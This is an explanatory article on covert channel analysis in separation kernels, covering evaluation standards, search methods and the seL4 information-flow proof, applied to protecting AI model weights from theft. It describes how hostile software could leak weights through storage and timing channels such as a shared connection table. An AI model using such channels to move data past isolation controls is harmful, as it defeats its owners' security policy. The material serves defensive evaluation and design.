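# Covert channel analysis in separation kernels and the theft of large AI model weights

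## What are separation kernels and covert channels?

A separation kernel is a small operating-system kernel that divides one computer into isolated partitions and lets data pass between them only along the routes listed in its configuration. A covert channel bypasses those routes and carries information in violation of the security policy, using something not meant for communication, such as the speed at which a neighbouring program runs. Covert channel analysis means searching systematically for such channels, estimating how many bits per second each could carry, and deciding what to do about them. The field developed around classified military data, but it now also applies to the weights of large AI models, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are larger than most older secrets and can run to hundreds of gigabytes, so a slow channel may take a very long time to leak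 them.

### One machine made to look like several

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed the separation kernel to solve a problem with the secure operating systems of the time. Their central kernel imposed one rule on the whole machine, typically that information must never move from a higher classification to a lower one, but ordinary services kept needing exemptions. For example, a print spooler ran at the highest classification so that it could read everybody's files, but it could not then delete the less secret ones after printing them, because deletion counts as writing to a lower classification. Designers therefore gave such programs special privileges, and anyone verifying the system had to verify those programs as well as the kernel.

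Rushby began with a set of physically separate computers connected by a few wires. The security of such a system depends on which wires exist and on what a few critical components do. A separation kernel recreates this arrangement inside a single processor, so that the software in each partition cannot tell its partition from a separate computer. One of Rushby's examples was a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. The software on the computer's side was too large to verify, and it needed a small unencrypted bypass for packet headers. The design added a simple "censor" to check that traffic on the bypass looked like headers. This reduced the software's ability to smuggle data through the bypass to an acceptable level, so the software did not have to be trusted.

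The fullest official statement of the idea is the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), a list of requirements from the Information Assurance Directorate of the US National Security Agency. It requires the kernel to assign every program and resource (a block of memory, a device, a file) to exactly one partition. It defines a flow by the program that acts, the resource it acts on, and the direction (reading or writing). The kernel must block all flows by default.

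Take a machine with three partitions. The first holds a model's weights and the program that runs the model. The second runs untrusted software, say a hardware vendor's diagnostic tool. The third has the network connection. The owner might configure these flows:

| Programs in | Memory of the weights partition | Memory of the untrusted partition | Memory of the network partition |
|---|---|---|---|
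| Weights partition | read, write | none | read, write |
| Untrusted partition | none | read, write | write |
| Network partition | none | none | read, write |

The program that runs the model reads users' questions from the network partition's memory and writes the answers back there. The diagnostic tool can send reports out but can read only its own data. No entry or combination of entries lets anything pass from the weights to the tool. A compromised program could try to hide data in the model's answers, but those leave by a route the owner has approved and can inspect.

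The table is coarse, since it would let the diagnostic tool overwrite users' questions. The profile also allows finer rules, each for a single program and a single block of memory, that take precedence over the rules for whole partitions. The owner could use these to restrict the tool to one buffer for its reports. The system's designer has to judge whether a table suits its purpose, because the kernel enforces whatever table it is given.

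The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold, and the case for a separation kernel is largely that it keeps this base small. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts the Linux kernel at around 20 million lines of code and seL4, a kernel from UNSW Sydney that can enforce a separation policy, at around ten thousand. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. By that rule, Linux would have 20,000 to 60,000 bugs and a kernel of seL4's size would have 10 to 30, few enough that a team can hope to find and fix them.

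Small size also makes mathematical proof practical. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years proving that 8,500 lines of C do what their specification requires. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take roughly a hundred times the work. But the proof covers only a single processor core, assumes that the hardware behaves as documented, and does not deal with leaks through timing.

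Separation kernels are small largely because they leave features out. Rushby's working example, a British kernel for the PDP-11/34 minicomputer, occupied about 5,000 words of memory. It gave each partition a fixed region of memory, did no scheduling (a partition ran until it gave up the processor), and banned devices from accessing memory directly. Nguyen, Levin and Irvine similarly argue in *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile* that a kernel can stay simple enough for the most demanding evaluations if its configuration cannot change while the machine runs. Each omission also removes a possible source of covert channels, which arise from things that two partitions might otherwise share.

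### From Lampson's confinement problem to a US definition

Eight years before Rushby's paper, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) asked how a customer could give private data to a service, meaning a program someone else wrote, and be sure that the service would not pass the data to the program's owner. Such a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a wrong answer from the service.

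Lampson listed ways the service could leak the data. It could write the data to a file, send it in a message, or encode a few bits in the bill. If the operating system stops two programs from opening the same file at once, the service could signal by opening and closing a file. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program notices the change in performance. This last channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding will get a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

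Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would solve the problem in principle, but Lampson thought this rule quite impractical because even the operating system's own services can leak. The operating system could instead control what the program feeds into each channel, for instance by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. Where that hurts performance too much, a customer who can tolerate some leakage may settle for a limit on the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Much of the later work on covert channels is about setting and checking such a limit.

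Lampson used "covert" more narrowly than people do now, applying it only to effects not intended to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine. He classed file locks as "storage" channels and the bill as a "legitimate" channel. Millen describes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* how the usage shifted. Storage and timing channels both came to be called covert channels, and smuggling data inside permitted messages became known as information hiding.

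In its evaluation criteria of the 1980s, the US Department of Defense defined a covert channel in the broader sense, as a communication channel that lets a process transfer information in a way that violates the system's security policy. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), the official companion on this topic, repeats the definition.

Under that definition, whether a path is a covert channel depends on the policy. In the example machine, a path from the weights partition to the diagnostic tool is a covert channel because the table forbids that flow. If the owner permitted it, the same path would be ordinary communication. If users may share their own files as they please, a hostile program running on a user's behalf can give the files away openly, and Gligor sees no point in asking whether it could also do so covertly. The Information Assurance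 Directorate also requires that a covert channel work indirectly, through the kernel's internal resources. If the diagnostic tool could read the weights partition's memory directly, that would be an ordinary kernel bug to be fixed.

### Storage channels and timing channels

In a storage channel, the sender changes some shared state and the receiver reads it without needing to measure time. Suppose the kernel keeps one table of open connections for all partitions, with a fixed number of slots. The diagnostic tool's next request fails if programs in the weights partition have taken every slot, and succeeds otherwise. The result gives the tool one bit of information about a partition it is not allowed to observe, without access to that partition's memory.

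Millen encountered a channel of this kind early on, just after proving that an experimental kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, the standard formal rule against downward flows. The kernel's designer explained that a highly classified program could signal to a less classified one by using up the disk quota. The proof covered access to data, and it did not treat a full disk as data. The remedy is to give each partition its own fixed share. Gligor agrees that this removes the channel but warns that it is not always possible, because reserved shares can sit idle and reduce performance.

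A timing channel conveys information through how long things take or when they happen. The usual example is the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor that holds recently used data. If a program in the weights partition uses a lot of memory, its data push the diagnostic tool's data out of the cache. When the tool next runs, it still gets correct results but takes longer, and with a clock it can tell whether the other program was busy or idle. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) explain in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* that such effects are hard to avoid because caches and similar components make programs faster based on what ran recently, so their state inevitably affects speed.

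Gligor sees no fundamental theoretical difference between storage and timing channels, and keeps the distinction for consistency with the official criteria. The distinction still matters a good deal in practice. Researchers have proved that seL4 has no storage channels through the state its specification describes, but Heiser reported in March 2026 that work on timing channels was still in progress. Software redesign can remove many storage channels, but timing channels through shared processors, buses and memory appear under any kernel design as long as partitions share the hardware. Giving each processor a private cache does not end them, because the processors still compete for the path to main memory.

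### Why the analysis assumes a cooperating sender

A side channel is an unintentional leak from a program. For example, an encryption routine has a side channel if it takes slightly longer for some keys than for others. A covert channel that is not also a side channel requires a program in the secret's partition that deliberately signals to a receiver elsewhere. Buckley and colleagues treat this as the worst case and direct their proofs at it. A limit that holds for the most effective deliberate sender also holds for accidental leaks through the same channel.

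It is reasonable to assume an enemy inside the weights partition, because the partition has to run a great deal of software and the purpose of a small trusted base is that nobody should need to verify it all. Gligor notes that most applications consist of untrusted code, any of which might contain a Trojan horse, a useful program with a hidden hostile function. An attacker might plant one in a software update, but planting one is not always necessary. Buckley and colleagues point to the Spectre attacks, which turned fragments of harmless code into a working sender by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time.

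Assuming a cooperating sender can make unlikely threats look likely. Millen notes that in a real attack, the hostile program must get in, find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period, while a cooperating receiver runs alongside and neither sets off an alarm. When Bob Morris was asked at a workshop whether anyone had actually tried to exploit such channels, he answered "Yes", but Millen records no details. Gligor sensibly leaves out channels that only administrators could use, because a corrupt administrator has easier ways to steal. The assumption is best used as a basis for setting limits, and it gives little indication of how often such attacks happen.

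### What model weights are, and who might want them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions that use numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values. The storage a model needs is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each, commonly one or two. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, or about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. The leading American companies generally do not publish the sizes of their closed models. The examples from here on use a model of 500 gigabytes, or 4 × 10^12 bits.

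Whoever copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. A state could run the model on its own computers, where the developer could not refuse requests, watch for misuse or close the account. It could retrain the model to stop refusing requests and use it for intelligence analysis or cyber operations, or search it for weaknesses to use against others who rely on it. The thief would still need suitable chips and competent engineers, and the weights lose value as newer models overtake them. The running example therefore assumes that the stolen weights stay useful for two years, though they might stay useful longer to a thief with no access to newer models.

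## What do high-assurance evaluations require of a covert channel analysis?

A high-assurance evaluation requires the developer to search systematically for covert channels, estimate the capacity of each one, and document the work well enough for evaluators to check it. The developer usually does not have to remove every channel. The US Department of Defense established this approach in the 1980s, and the 2007 protection profile for separation kernels kept it. Under both sets of requirements, the official who approves a machine for use with particular data, called the accreditor, decides how much leakage is acceptable.

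### Classes B2, B3 and A1

The Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in 1983 and adopted them as a standard in 1985. The criteria rank systems in classes from D (lowest) to A1 (highest), and covert channel requirements begin at class B2. Gligor describes these requirements class by class.

For B2, the developer must search thoroughly for storage channels and determine the maximum rate of each by measurement or engineering estimate. The system must be able to log the events that a storage channel would involve, although the logging does not have to be switched on. The documentation must cover the results of the analysis, the trade-offs in restricting the channels, the rates of those that logging cannot detect, and tests of the countermeasures. For the shared table of connections described earlier, the developer would record the table, the kernel calls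 that fill it, the calls that reveal it is full, the time these calls take, and the resulting rate. Gligor adds that independent evaluators should get the same results when they apply the same method to the same material.

Class B3 extends the search to timing channels. The developer must describe how each channel could work and identify every component that provides an independent source of timing, such as a second processor, since a receiver needs something to time events against. The auditing requirement still covers only storage channels. Gligor regards auditing as impractical for some timing channels, including those through hardware that several processors share. The criteria were therefore stricter about storage channels, which a software redesign can often remove, than about timing channels that persist on shared hardware.

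Class A1 adds formal methods, meaning mathematical analysis of a precise specification of the trusted computing base. Some channels arise only from details of the code that the specification leaves out, so Gligor wants developers to analyse the source code too, unless they have already covered it in showing that the code matches the specification.

In all three classes, developers estimate the channel's maximum bandwidth. Gligor tells them to assume that the channel has no noise, that no other programs are running, and that the sender and receiver spend almost no time synchronising. Later tests measure the bandwidth that remains once the countermeasures are in place. Gligor also advises developers to consider aggregation, the use of several channels together, though the criteria neither require nor recommend it.

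### The thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 100 bits per second

None of the three classes requires covert channels to stay below a maximum rate. The well-known figures come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the criteria that contains advice for developers on which rates are too high.

| Maximum rate of the channel | Advice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Too fast for a system that claims to be secure | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed |
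| 1 to 100 bits per second | Reduce or eliminate where performance allows; be able to audit the rest | Eliminating them all may slow the system too much, while auditing need not |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings, but be able to audit | These channels lie deep in the design and are expensive to slow down |
| Below 0.1 bits per second | No action | None stated |

Gligor reads the advice a little more strictly and says developers should eliminate every channel above 0.1 bits per second where they can. Even on that reading, a system can pass with channels faster than 1 bit per second if slowing them is impractical.

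The reasons given for these limits are weak. The argument for 100 bits per second, or about twelve characters a second, is that nobody should call a computer secure if it can leak as fast as an ordinary terminal prints. The lower limits reflect what developers could achieve at a tolerable cost. None of these limits depends on how large the secret is or how long it stays valuable. Gligor concedes that the values of 0.1 and 1 bit per second are "not justified based on any specific policy", and argues that the right limits depend on the application.

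Those limits differ widely between two worked cases in the guide. In one, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2.1 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold, would take about 200 seconds to leak one image. In an hour it could leak at most 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor calls this threat negligible and would accept the channel, or even a faster one.

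The other case is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for an eight-hour login session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to ignore under the general advice, leaks a key in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second, so that leaking a key would take the whole session.

The conclusion in the satellite case depends on auditing and on the low value of a few images, as well as on the size of the data. The full collection is about 2.1 × 10^10 bits, which the same channel could carry in 24 days if it ran day and night. Gligor expects an audit to notice a channel that runs that long. The conclusion also assumes that a few images are worth little to the thief. Gligor suggests that separate, trusted software may have to process more sensitive information, such as the source of the images.

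The accreditor also has to consider who could receive a leak. Gligor thinks 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be acceptable in a B2 system that holds only Top Secret and Secret data and cannot leak to anyone below Secret. The same rate could be unacceptable in an A1 system with a wider range of data and users.

### What AVA_CCA_EXP.2 requires

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, replaced the US classes. It grades the depth of an evaluation by evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. Version 2.3 of the standard included a family of requirements for covert channel analysis, AVA_CCA, which applied from EAL5 upwards. The Information Assurance Directorate used a modified version, AVA_CCA_EXP.2, in its 2007 profile for separation kernels.

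The developer must search for covert channels between partitions, but not within them. The Directorate sets this limit because a partition typically represents something like a classification level, and the concern is information that crosses from one level to another. In the example machine, the search covers a path from the weights partition to the diagnostic tool, but not a path between two programs inside the weights partition. If the owner keeps an encryption key in the same partition as the software that runs the model, the search does not cover leaks between them.

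The finer rules for individual programs and blocks of memory are outside the search too. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote the profile, say in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (2010) that without the rules between partitions the covert channel requirements would be "vacuous". Yet the final profile allows a configuration that enforces only the finer rules, which they list among the inconsistencies left by a late change of policy. An owner who relies on the analysis should make sure the partition rules are switched on.

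The search for covert channels must be systematic, and the developer must supply evidence that it is. The documentation has to describe the procedures for finding channels and the information an analyst needs to carry them out. Even a long list of channels the engineers happened to think of would not meet this requirement.

The developer must estimate each channel's capacity in the worst case and explain how they estimated it. They must also describe the worst-case exploitation scenario, which is how a sender and receiver would use the channel to greatest effect. The evaluator can then test the estimate by looking for a faster way to use the same channel. If there is one, the estimate is too low.

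The documentation must also state all assumptions, such as the number of active processors or the precision of the clocks that programs can read. An estimate may no longer hold if the owner changes one of them. NSA's *Information Assurance Guidance for Systems Based on a Security Real-Time Operating System* (2005) similarly allows a system to use a processor's cache if the cache was on during the kernel's evaluation. It also calls for any device that can access memory directly to be evaluated at the same level as the kernel. On an AI host, that would include the graphics processors or other accelerators that run the model, which are far more complicated than the kernel.

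Commercial laboratories carry out much of a Common Criteria evaluation, but AVA_CCA_EXP.2 requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to check the covert channel analysis. NSA evaluators confirm that the documentation is complete and that the results show the kernel meets its functional requirements. They then test selected parts of the analysis. Confidence in the untested channels depends on the developer's documents and the evaluators' reading of them.

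AVA_CCA_EXP.2 sets no maximum rate for covert channels. One of the profile's objectives is for the kernel to satisfy "covert channel mitigation metrics", but the requirement gives no values for them. The evaluation therefore gives the owner a list of channels with estimated speeds, and the owner has to judge whether those speeds are acceptable for a particular secret.

### If channels remain, the programs must be trustworthy

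The profile explicitly allows an evaluated kernel to have covert channels. It deals with them through an assumption about how the owner will use the machine (A.COVERT_CHANNELS) and a matching objective (OE.COVERT_CHANNELS). If storage or timing channels exist, every program on the machine must have "assurance sufficient to outweigh the risk" that it will use them to violate the policy. The Information Assurance Directorate measures this against the data each program can access.

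According to the accompanying rationale, if the owner cannot tolerate the risk from the remaining channels, the programs should be trustworthy enough not to use them. The owner might establish this by having the programs evaluated too. Their assurance should at least match the value of the data. For the threats the profile addresses, it should equal the kernel's, which the rationale gives as "EAL6+". Levin and colleagues call that label an editorial oversight, because the profile claims no EAL. Their correction removes only the label, so the programs' assurance should still equal the kernel's.

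This is a serious problem for a host with a large untrusted software stack. In the example machine, the diagnostic tool cannot read the weights, so it needs little assurance to protect them. The software in the weights partition needs much more. On a typical AI host, that software includes a program to serve requests, a machine-learning framework, numerical libraries, device drivers and often a complete copy of Linux. Nobody has evaluated a stack of that size as thoroughly as a separation kernel, and the stack changes with every update.

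The owner bought a separation kernel partly to avoid having to trust the software running on it. But if covert channels remain, the profile's assumption means the owner must still trust that software, at least in the partition that holds the secret. Even then the secret is not fully protected, because attacks such as Spectre can make honest software leak it.

The owner could move the most sensitive items into small, simple partitions that an evaluator could realistically examine because they contain little code. This is feasible for an encryption key but much harder for the weights, because the software that runs the model has to use them constantly.

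Alternatively, the owner could argue that the risk is tolerable. The wording leaves some room for this because it weighs assurance against risk, which depends partly on how much data a channel can carry. If the channels together are too slow to remove a useful part of the weights within two years, untrusted software in the weights partition may be an acceptable risk to the weights. The Directorate did not make this argument, and its rationale ties assurance to the value of the data without mentioning its size. An owner who relies on this argument has to convince the accreditor and make a separate case for every smaller secret in the same partition.

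Under the NSA guidance of 2005, a system whose users are all cleared for all its data needs no system-level covert channel analysis, though individual components such as encryption devices may still need one. The NSA recommends a systematic analysis, with particular attention to cryptography, for a physically secure system that holds Top Secret data and has some users without full clearance. It also recommends a systematic analysis for a system that holds Secret data, has uncleared users, and connects to networks with a path to the internet.

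This analysis has a wider scope than AVA_CCA_EXP.2. It includes channels inside a partition and channels between partitions on different processors. The NSA accepts that some channels will remain because programs need to share resources efficiently and respond on time. It lets the officials who certify and accredit the system decide how much risk is acceptable.

The NSA offers no such guidance for systems that combine Top Secret data, uncleared users and extensive network connections, and recommends redesigning them instead. The necessary protection would exceed "high robustness", the NSA's most demanding level, and would probably be impractical. An AI company that serves the public also has uncleared users and extensive connections, though the comparison is inexact. If the company considered its weights as sensitive as Top Secret data, following the NSA's recommendation would mean splitting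 up its system before measuring covert channels.

### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008) reported that Integrity, from Green Hills Software, was the first operating system to pass an evaluation at this level. Evaluation of its source code had begun in 2005. In Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), Green Hills still described Integrity as the only operating system certified against the profile.

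The Information Assurance Directorate profile was archived on 1 September 2011, a little over four years after its certification. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" to complex commodity platforms. Assurance maintenance means keeping the evidence valid as the product and its hardware change. The NSA continued to recommend separation kernels as a sound design and told developers to keep consulting the profile, but it stopped supporting the certification of operating systems by themselves and focused on the evidence for a whole system in its setting.

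Vendors disagreed about what the withdrawal meant. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, which makes a competing kernel, told Aviation Today that an evaluation at EAL5 or above cannot account for the environment in which a product will run. He also said that, as far as SYSGO knew, nobody had maintained the certificates issued under the profile, so flaws discovered since then remained in the certified versions. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills called that point technically correct but irrelevant. He said that nobody had published a vulnerability in the product and that the company gave customers updated evidence to the same standard.

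Both companies had something to sell, but the NSA's own reasons apply especially to AI hosts. A server with dozens of processor cores and several accelerators is a complex commodity platform, and owners often replace its hardware and update its drivers. An old certificate for a kernel on an aircraft computer reveals little about the timing channels on such a server. The requirements in AVA_CCA_EXP.2 are still a good checklist, because none of them depends on the type of machine.

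### Later Common Criteria versions, European profiles and SC-31

Version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, first published in 2006, dropped AVA_CCA as a separate family, and the 2022 edition does not restore it. Covert channels now come under general vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN, in which the evaluator looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. The Criteria no longer include a standard requirement for the developer to search systematically for covert channels and report the capacity of each one. The attention covert channels receive therefore depends more on the evaluator and on the security claims for the product.

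A customer can still ask for a definite limit. The standard's catalogue of security functions includes requirements to limit the capacity of "illicit information flows", and stricter ones to eliminate such flows. But somebody has to choose one of these requirements and, if it sets a limit, fill in the maximum.

*EURO MILS Protection Profile V2.03* (Furgel and Saftig, 2016) set a minimum of EAL5 with additions, under version 3.1 of the standard. A later European project, certMILS, drafted a base profile for separation kernels, and *White Paper MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft* (Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues) reported on how well it would work alongside other profiles. Version 3.1 has no ready-made equivalent of AVA_CCA, so profile writers must add their own requirement or rely on the vulnerability analysis. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a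 European certificate comes with a list of channels and their capacities, and should ask for the analysis itself.

Outside product evaluation, the main US requirement is control SC-31 in Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SC-31 requires an organisation to analyse communications within its whole system, identify possible covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. The organisation chooses whether to cover storage channels, timing channels or both. Three optional enhancements add testing which channels an attacker could exploit, reducing their bandwidth to values that the organisation sets, and measuring the bandwidth of selected channels in the operational environment. Like AVA_CCA_EXP.2, SC-31 has no fixed bandwidth threshold.

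NIST also publishes low, moderate and high baselines, which are the sets of controls federal agencies start with, depending on how much harm a breach could do. None of them includes SC-31, so an organisation has to add it. A system can therefore meet even the high baseline without anyone having looked for covert channels.

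## How does an analyst find the covert channels in a kernel?

Gligor breaks a covert channel in a kernel into three parts: a variable inside the trusted computing base, the kernel calls that can alter it, and the kernel calls that let a program view it. The analyst must find every such combination that can carry information across a boundary in violation of the policy. In the shared table of connections, for example, the variable is the set of free slots, and the call that opens a connection both alters and views it. Once developers know the variable and the calls, they know where in the code to add delays, noise or logging.

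A security course at UC Davis (2026) still teaches four search methods, all more than thirty years old: the shared resource matrix, information-flow analysis, noninterference and covert flow trees (diagrams of the sequences of calls that could pass a signal). Gligor's guide covers all except the flow trees. The four methods differ in how much of the work a computer can do, and in whether they tend to miss channels or raise false alarms.

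### The shared resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) describes a method that an analyst can carry out by hand with little more than a description of the system. The analyst draws a table with the kernel calls along one side and the shared variables along the other, then marks whether each call can alter or view each variable.

A storage channel needs a variable that one program can alter and another can view, and some way for the two programs to start communicating and stay synchronized. An analyst can use the matrix to quickly rule out any variable that no call alters or no call views. Working out whether two programs could actually use the remaining variables takes what Kemmerer calls "imagination and insight into the system".

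Suppose the kernel of the example machine handles connections with three calls:

- Open looks for a free slot in the connection table. If it finds one, it fills the slot, records the caller's partition as the owner, adds one to a running connection number and returns the new number. If the table is full, it returns an error.
- Share lets another program in the same partition use an open connection. It checks the owner and raises the slot's count of users.
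- Close checks the owner and frees the slot.

In the matrix, a call "views" a variable if the call's result can depend on it. A program that tries to share or close a connection its partition does not own gets the same error whether the connection belongs to another partition or does not exist.

| Variable | Open | Share | Close | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection table | alter, view | alter | alter | real channel |
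| Owner of each slot | alter | view | alter, view | potential channel only |
| Last connection number | alter, view | none | none | real channel |

Every row contains both an "alter" and a "view", so all three variables are potential channels. A potential channel is real only if there is a workable scenario for using it, here one in which a program in the weights partition sends information to the diagnostic tool. Only three of the matrix's eight pairs of an altering call and a viewing call have such a scenario.

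Two of these pairs give the full-table channel described earlier, in which the sender fills the table with Open or makes room with Close, and the tool checks with Open. Share doesn't help the sender because it changes only the number of users recorded in a slot, not whether the slot is free. Gligor gives a similar case from Secure Xenix, a security-enhanced version of Unix. The call that creates a new process only raises a count in the table of open files, so a sender cannot use it to fill the table.

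There is no scenario for the owner variable. The tool can try to close a connection that belongs to the weights partition, but the error shows only that the tool does not own the connection, which is not new information. The channel would be real if the kernel returned one error for "not yours" and another for "no such connection".

The connection number is easy to overlook. If the tool's last connection was number 7 and its next is number 12, other partitions opened four connections in between. Gligor calls this an event-count channel, while a full table gives a resource-exhaustion channel. Giving each partition its own share of the slots would remove the resource-exhaustion channel, but the connection numbers would still leak information until each partition also had its own number sequence.

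A call can also view a variable indirectly. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation reads the password file and updates a list of active users, and a second operation reads only the list. If the update depends on the passwords, the second operation could reveal something about them. The analyst adds an indirect "view" of the password file to the second operation's column and repeats this across the matrix until no new entries appear. Kemmerer calls the result the transitive closure and notes that a program can compute it.

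Kemmerer tested the method on an imaginary system with eight calls for reading, writing, opening and locking files. He dismissed a pairing if the two processes could already communicate legally, if the receiver would learn nothing useful, or if the sender and receiver were the same process. The lock on a file and the list of processes reading it remained as potential storage channels. For example, when a process that may only read a file opens it, a process that may only write to that file finds that it cannot lock the file.

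The quality of the matrix depends on the system description used to build it. When Kemmerer moved from an English description to a formal specification, he found a variable that the first matrix had omitted. The English description also gave no maximum size for the list of readers, but in a real program the list has one, so it can fill up and create another channel.

Gligor reports that a matrix for Secure Xenix based on the reference manuals missed about half of the calls that an automated analysis of the source code found to affect one variable, and a third of those it found to affect another. An evaluator who receives a matrix should therefore ask what the developer based it on.

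The method works less well for timing channels. Kemmerer found one in the imaginary system after adding a clock and a call that let a process give up the processor early. But Gligor says the method offers no specific help in identifying timing channels, and UT Austin's lecture notes *Detecting Covert Channels* present it as a method for storage channels only.

Kemmerer also assumed a single processor on which only one process is active at a time. On a server with dozens of cores, two programs can slow each other down by competing for memory without making any kernel call. A matrix whose columns are all kernel calls cannot record this, so the analyst has to add processor instructions and hardware components to it.

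### Information-flow analysis and its false alarms

Information-flow analysis automates much of the reading with a tool that applies a rule to each statement in a formal specification or source code. The statement "a := b" moves information from "b" to "a". The statement "if free = 0 then result := error else result := ok" moves information from "free" to "result" without copying one into the other. This is how an error message reveals to a program that the connection table is full.

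The tool combines the flows along each path through the code into a formula, which is true if the policy allows them all. A theorem prover, a program that constructs mathematical proofs, then tries to prove the formula. If the prover fails, the analyst has a possible channel to examine.

According to Gligor, this method finds every flow in the analysed text that leads to a covert channel. It also produces many false alarms. In an analysis of SCOMP, a secure computer system from Honeywell, only 14 of the 68 formulas left unproven corresponded to covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, of which one was genuine.

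The main cause is that these tools give every variable a fixed security level, while a kernel variable may hold data from different partitions at different times. Gligor's example is a Secure Xenix call that writes a setting into a message queue and can also read it back. The kernel checks the caller's rights before both steps, so no illegal flow can occur. A tool that tracks only the assignments still finds a path from writer to reader and raises a false alarm.

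An analysis that accounts for the access checks avoids these errors, but doing it by hand for Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. A later tool automated the analysis, but an analyst still had to decide which of the remaining channels were real, because a flow may exist in the code without any program being able to trigger it. In Unix, for instance, the calls for reading and writing a file share an internal routine, but a program that calls "read" can never trigger the flows reserved for "write". Gligor does not consider this step laborious, since there are typically several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows the tool starts with.

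Analysing the specification can reveal a channel while the design is still easy to change, but it can miss channels in code that the specification doesn't cover. Much of SCOMP's code, including code for performance monitoring, logging and debugging, had no counterpart in its formal specification. Developers had considered this code irrelevant to the security policy, but its variables could serve as storage channels.

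### Noninterference

Noninterference approaches the problem from the receiver's side. Instead of listing paths, the analyst tries to prove that nothing one partition does makes any difference to what another can observe. Goguen and Meseguer gave the first general definition in 1982. Let X be the weights partition and Y the diagnostic tool, and let w be any sequence of requests to the kernel that ends with a request from Y. Write w/X for the same sequence with all of X's requests deleted, and Y(w) for the answer Y gets to its last request. X does not interfere with Y if, for every possible w,

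Y(w) = Y(w/X).

The kernel with the running connection number fails this test. If the weights partition opens four connections, the tool's next connection is number 12, but if those four requests are deleted, it is number 8. The attempted proof fails at the counter, so the analyst finds it without having suspected it beforehand.

Checking every possible history is impractical, so analysts compare states of the machine instead. Two states are equivalent for the tool if it could never tell them apart, now or later, by making requests. Gligor lists three things to prove:

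- The answers the tool receives depend only on variables it may see.
- A request from the weights partition never changes those variables.
- Any request turns two states that look alike to the tool into two states that still look alike.

Each concerns a single step, and together they imply noninterference for sequences of any length.

Noninterference analysis avoids the false alarms of flow analysis, but it requires a formal specification or source code and extensive proofs. In 1993 Gligor thought that applying it by hand might be impractical for a trusted computing base of significant size, and no automated tools could yet handle one. Gligor thought it better suited to isolated trusted processes than to kernels, which contain many shared variables.

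### The seL4 information-flow proof

Twenty years later, *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proved a form of noninterference for a whole kernel. The proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C that implement seL4, and a computer checked every step. The proof assumes that all programs running after start-up are malicious, work together, and know the code and configuration of the entire system.

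They proved a property called nonleakage. If two copies of the example machine start out identical except for the contents of the weights partition, and both run for the same number of steps, nonleakage requires the diagnostic tool's partition to be identical in both copies at the end. Nothing in that partition can therefore depend on the weights.

This is slightly weaker than the 1982 definition because it lets a partition detect that other partitions have had their turns to run. Murray and colleagues chose it because seL4 in this configuration gives partitions turns on a fixed schedule that isn't secret from any of them, so hiding that a turn took place would achieve nothing.

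The seL4 proof establishes the property for the kernel's specification, then carries it over to the C code using the earlier proof that the code meets the specification. This works only if the specification determines everything that programs can observe. If it allowed the kernel to return any unused number as an identifier, for example, code that chose the number based on another partition's secret would meet the specification and still leak information about the secret.

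Removing such freedom from the specification took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. In the process, the team found several possible storage channels, where the kernel made visible choices using internal data that the specification had left out.

The proof also revealed a channel that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Programs in seL4 access an object, such as a block of memory, through a token called a capability, and the kernel deletes the object when its last capability is deleted. A partition that deleted its own capability might therefore be able to tell whether another partition still had one. The team prevented this without rewriting the kernel. They required the system to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, stored where no partition can reach it, so that no partition can delete the last one.

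Apart from one minor change to simplify the proof, the only new C code was a scheduler for partitions. The team dealt with the other problems by restricting how an owner may configure the system:

| Restriction | Reason |
|---|---|
| Partitions take turns on a fixed schedule | The choice of who runs next must not depend on what any partition does |
| Only the timer can interrupt the processor, so drivers must keep checking their devices | The kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's |
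| Links between partitions are permanent | Destroying a one-way link would send a signal in both directions |
| Devices cannot access memory directly | The proof's model of the hardware does not include such access |

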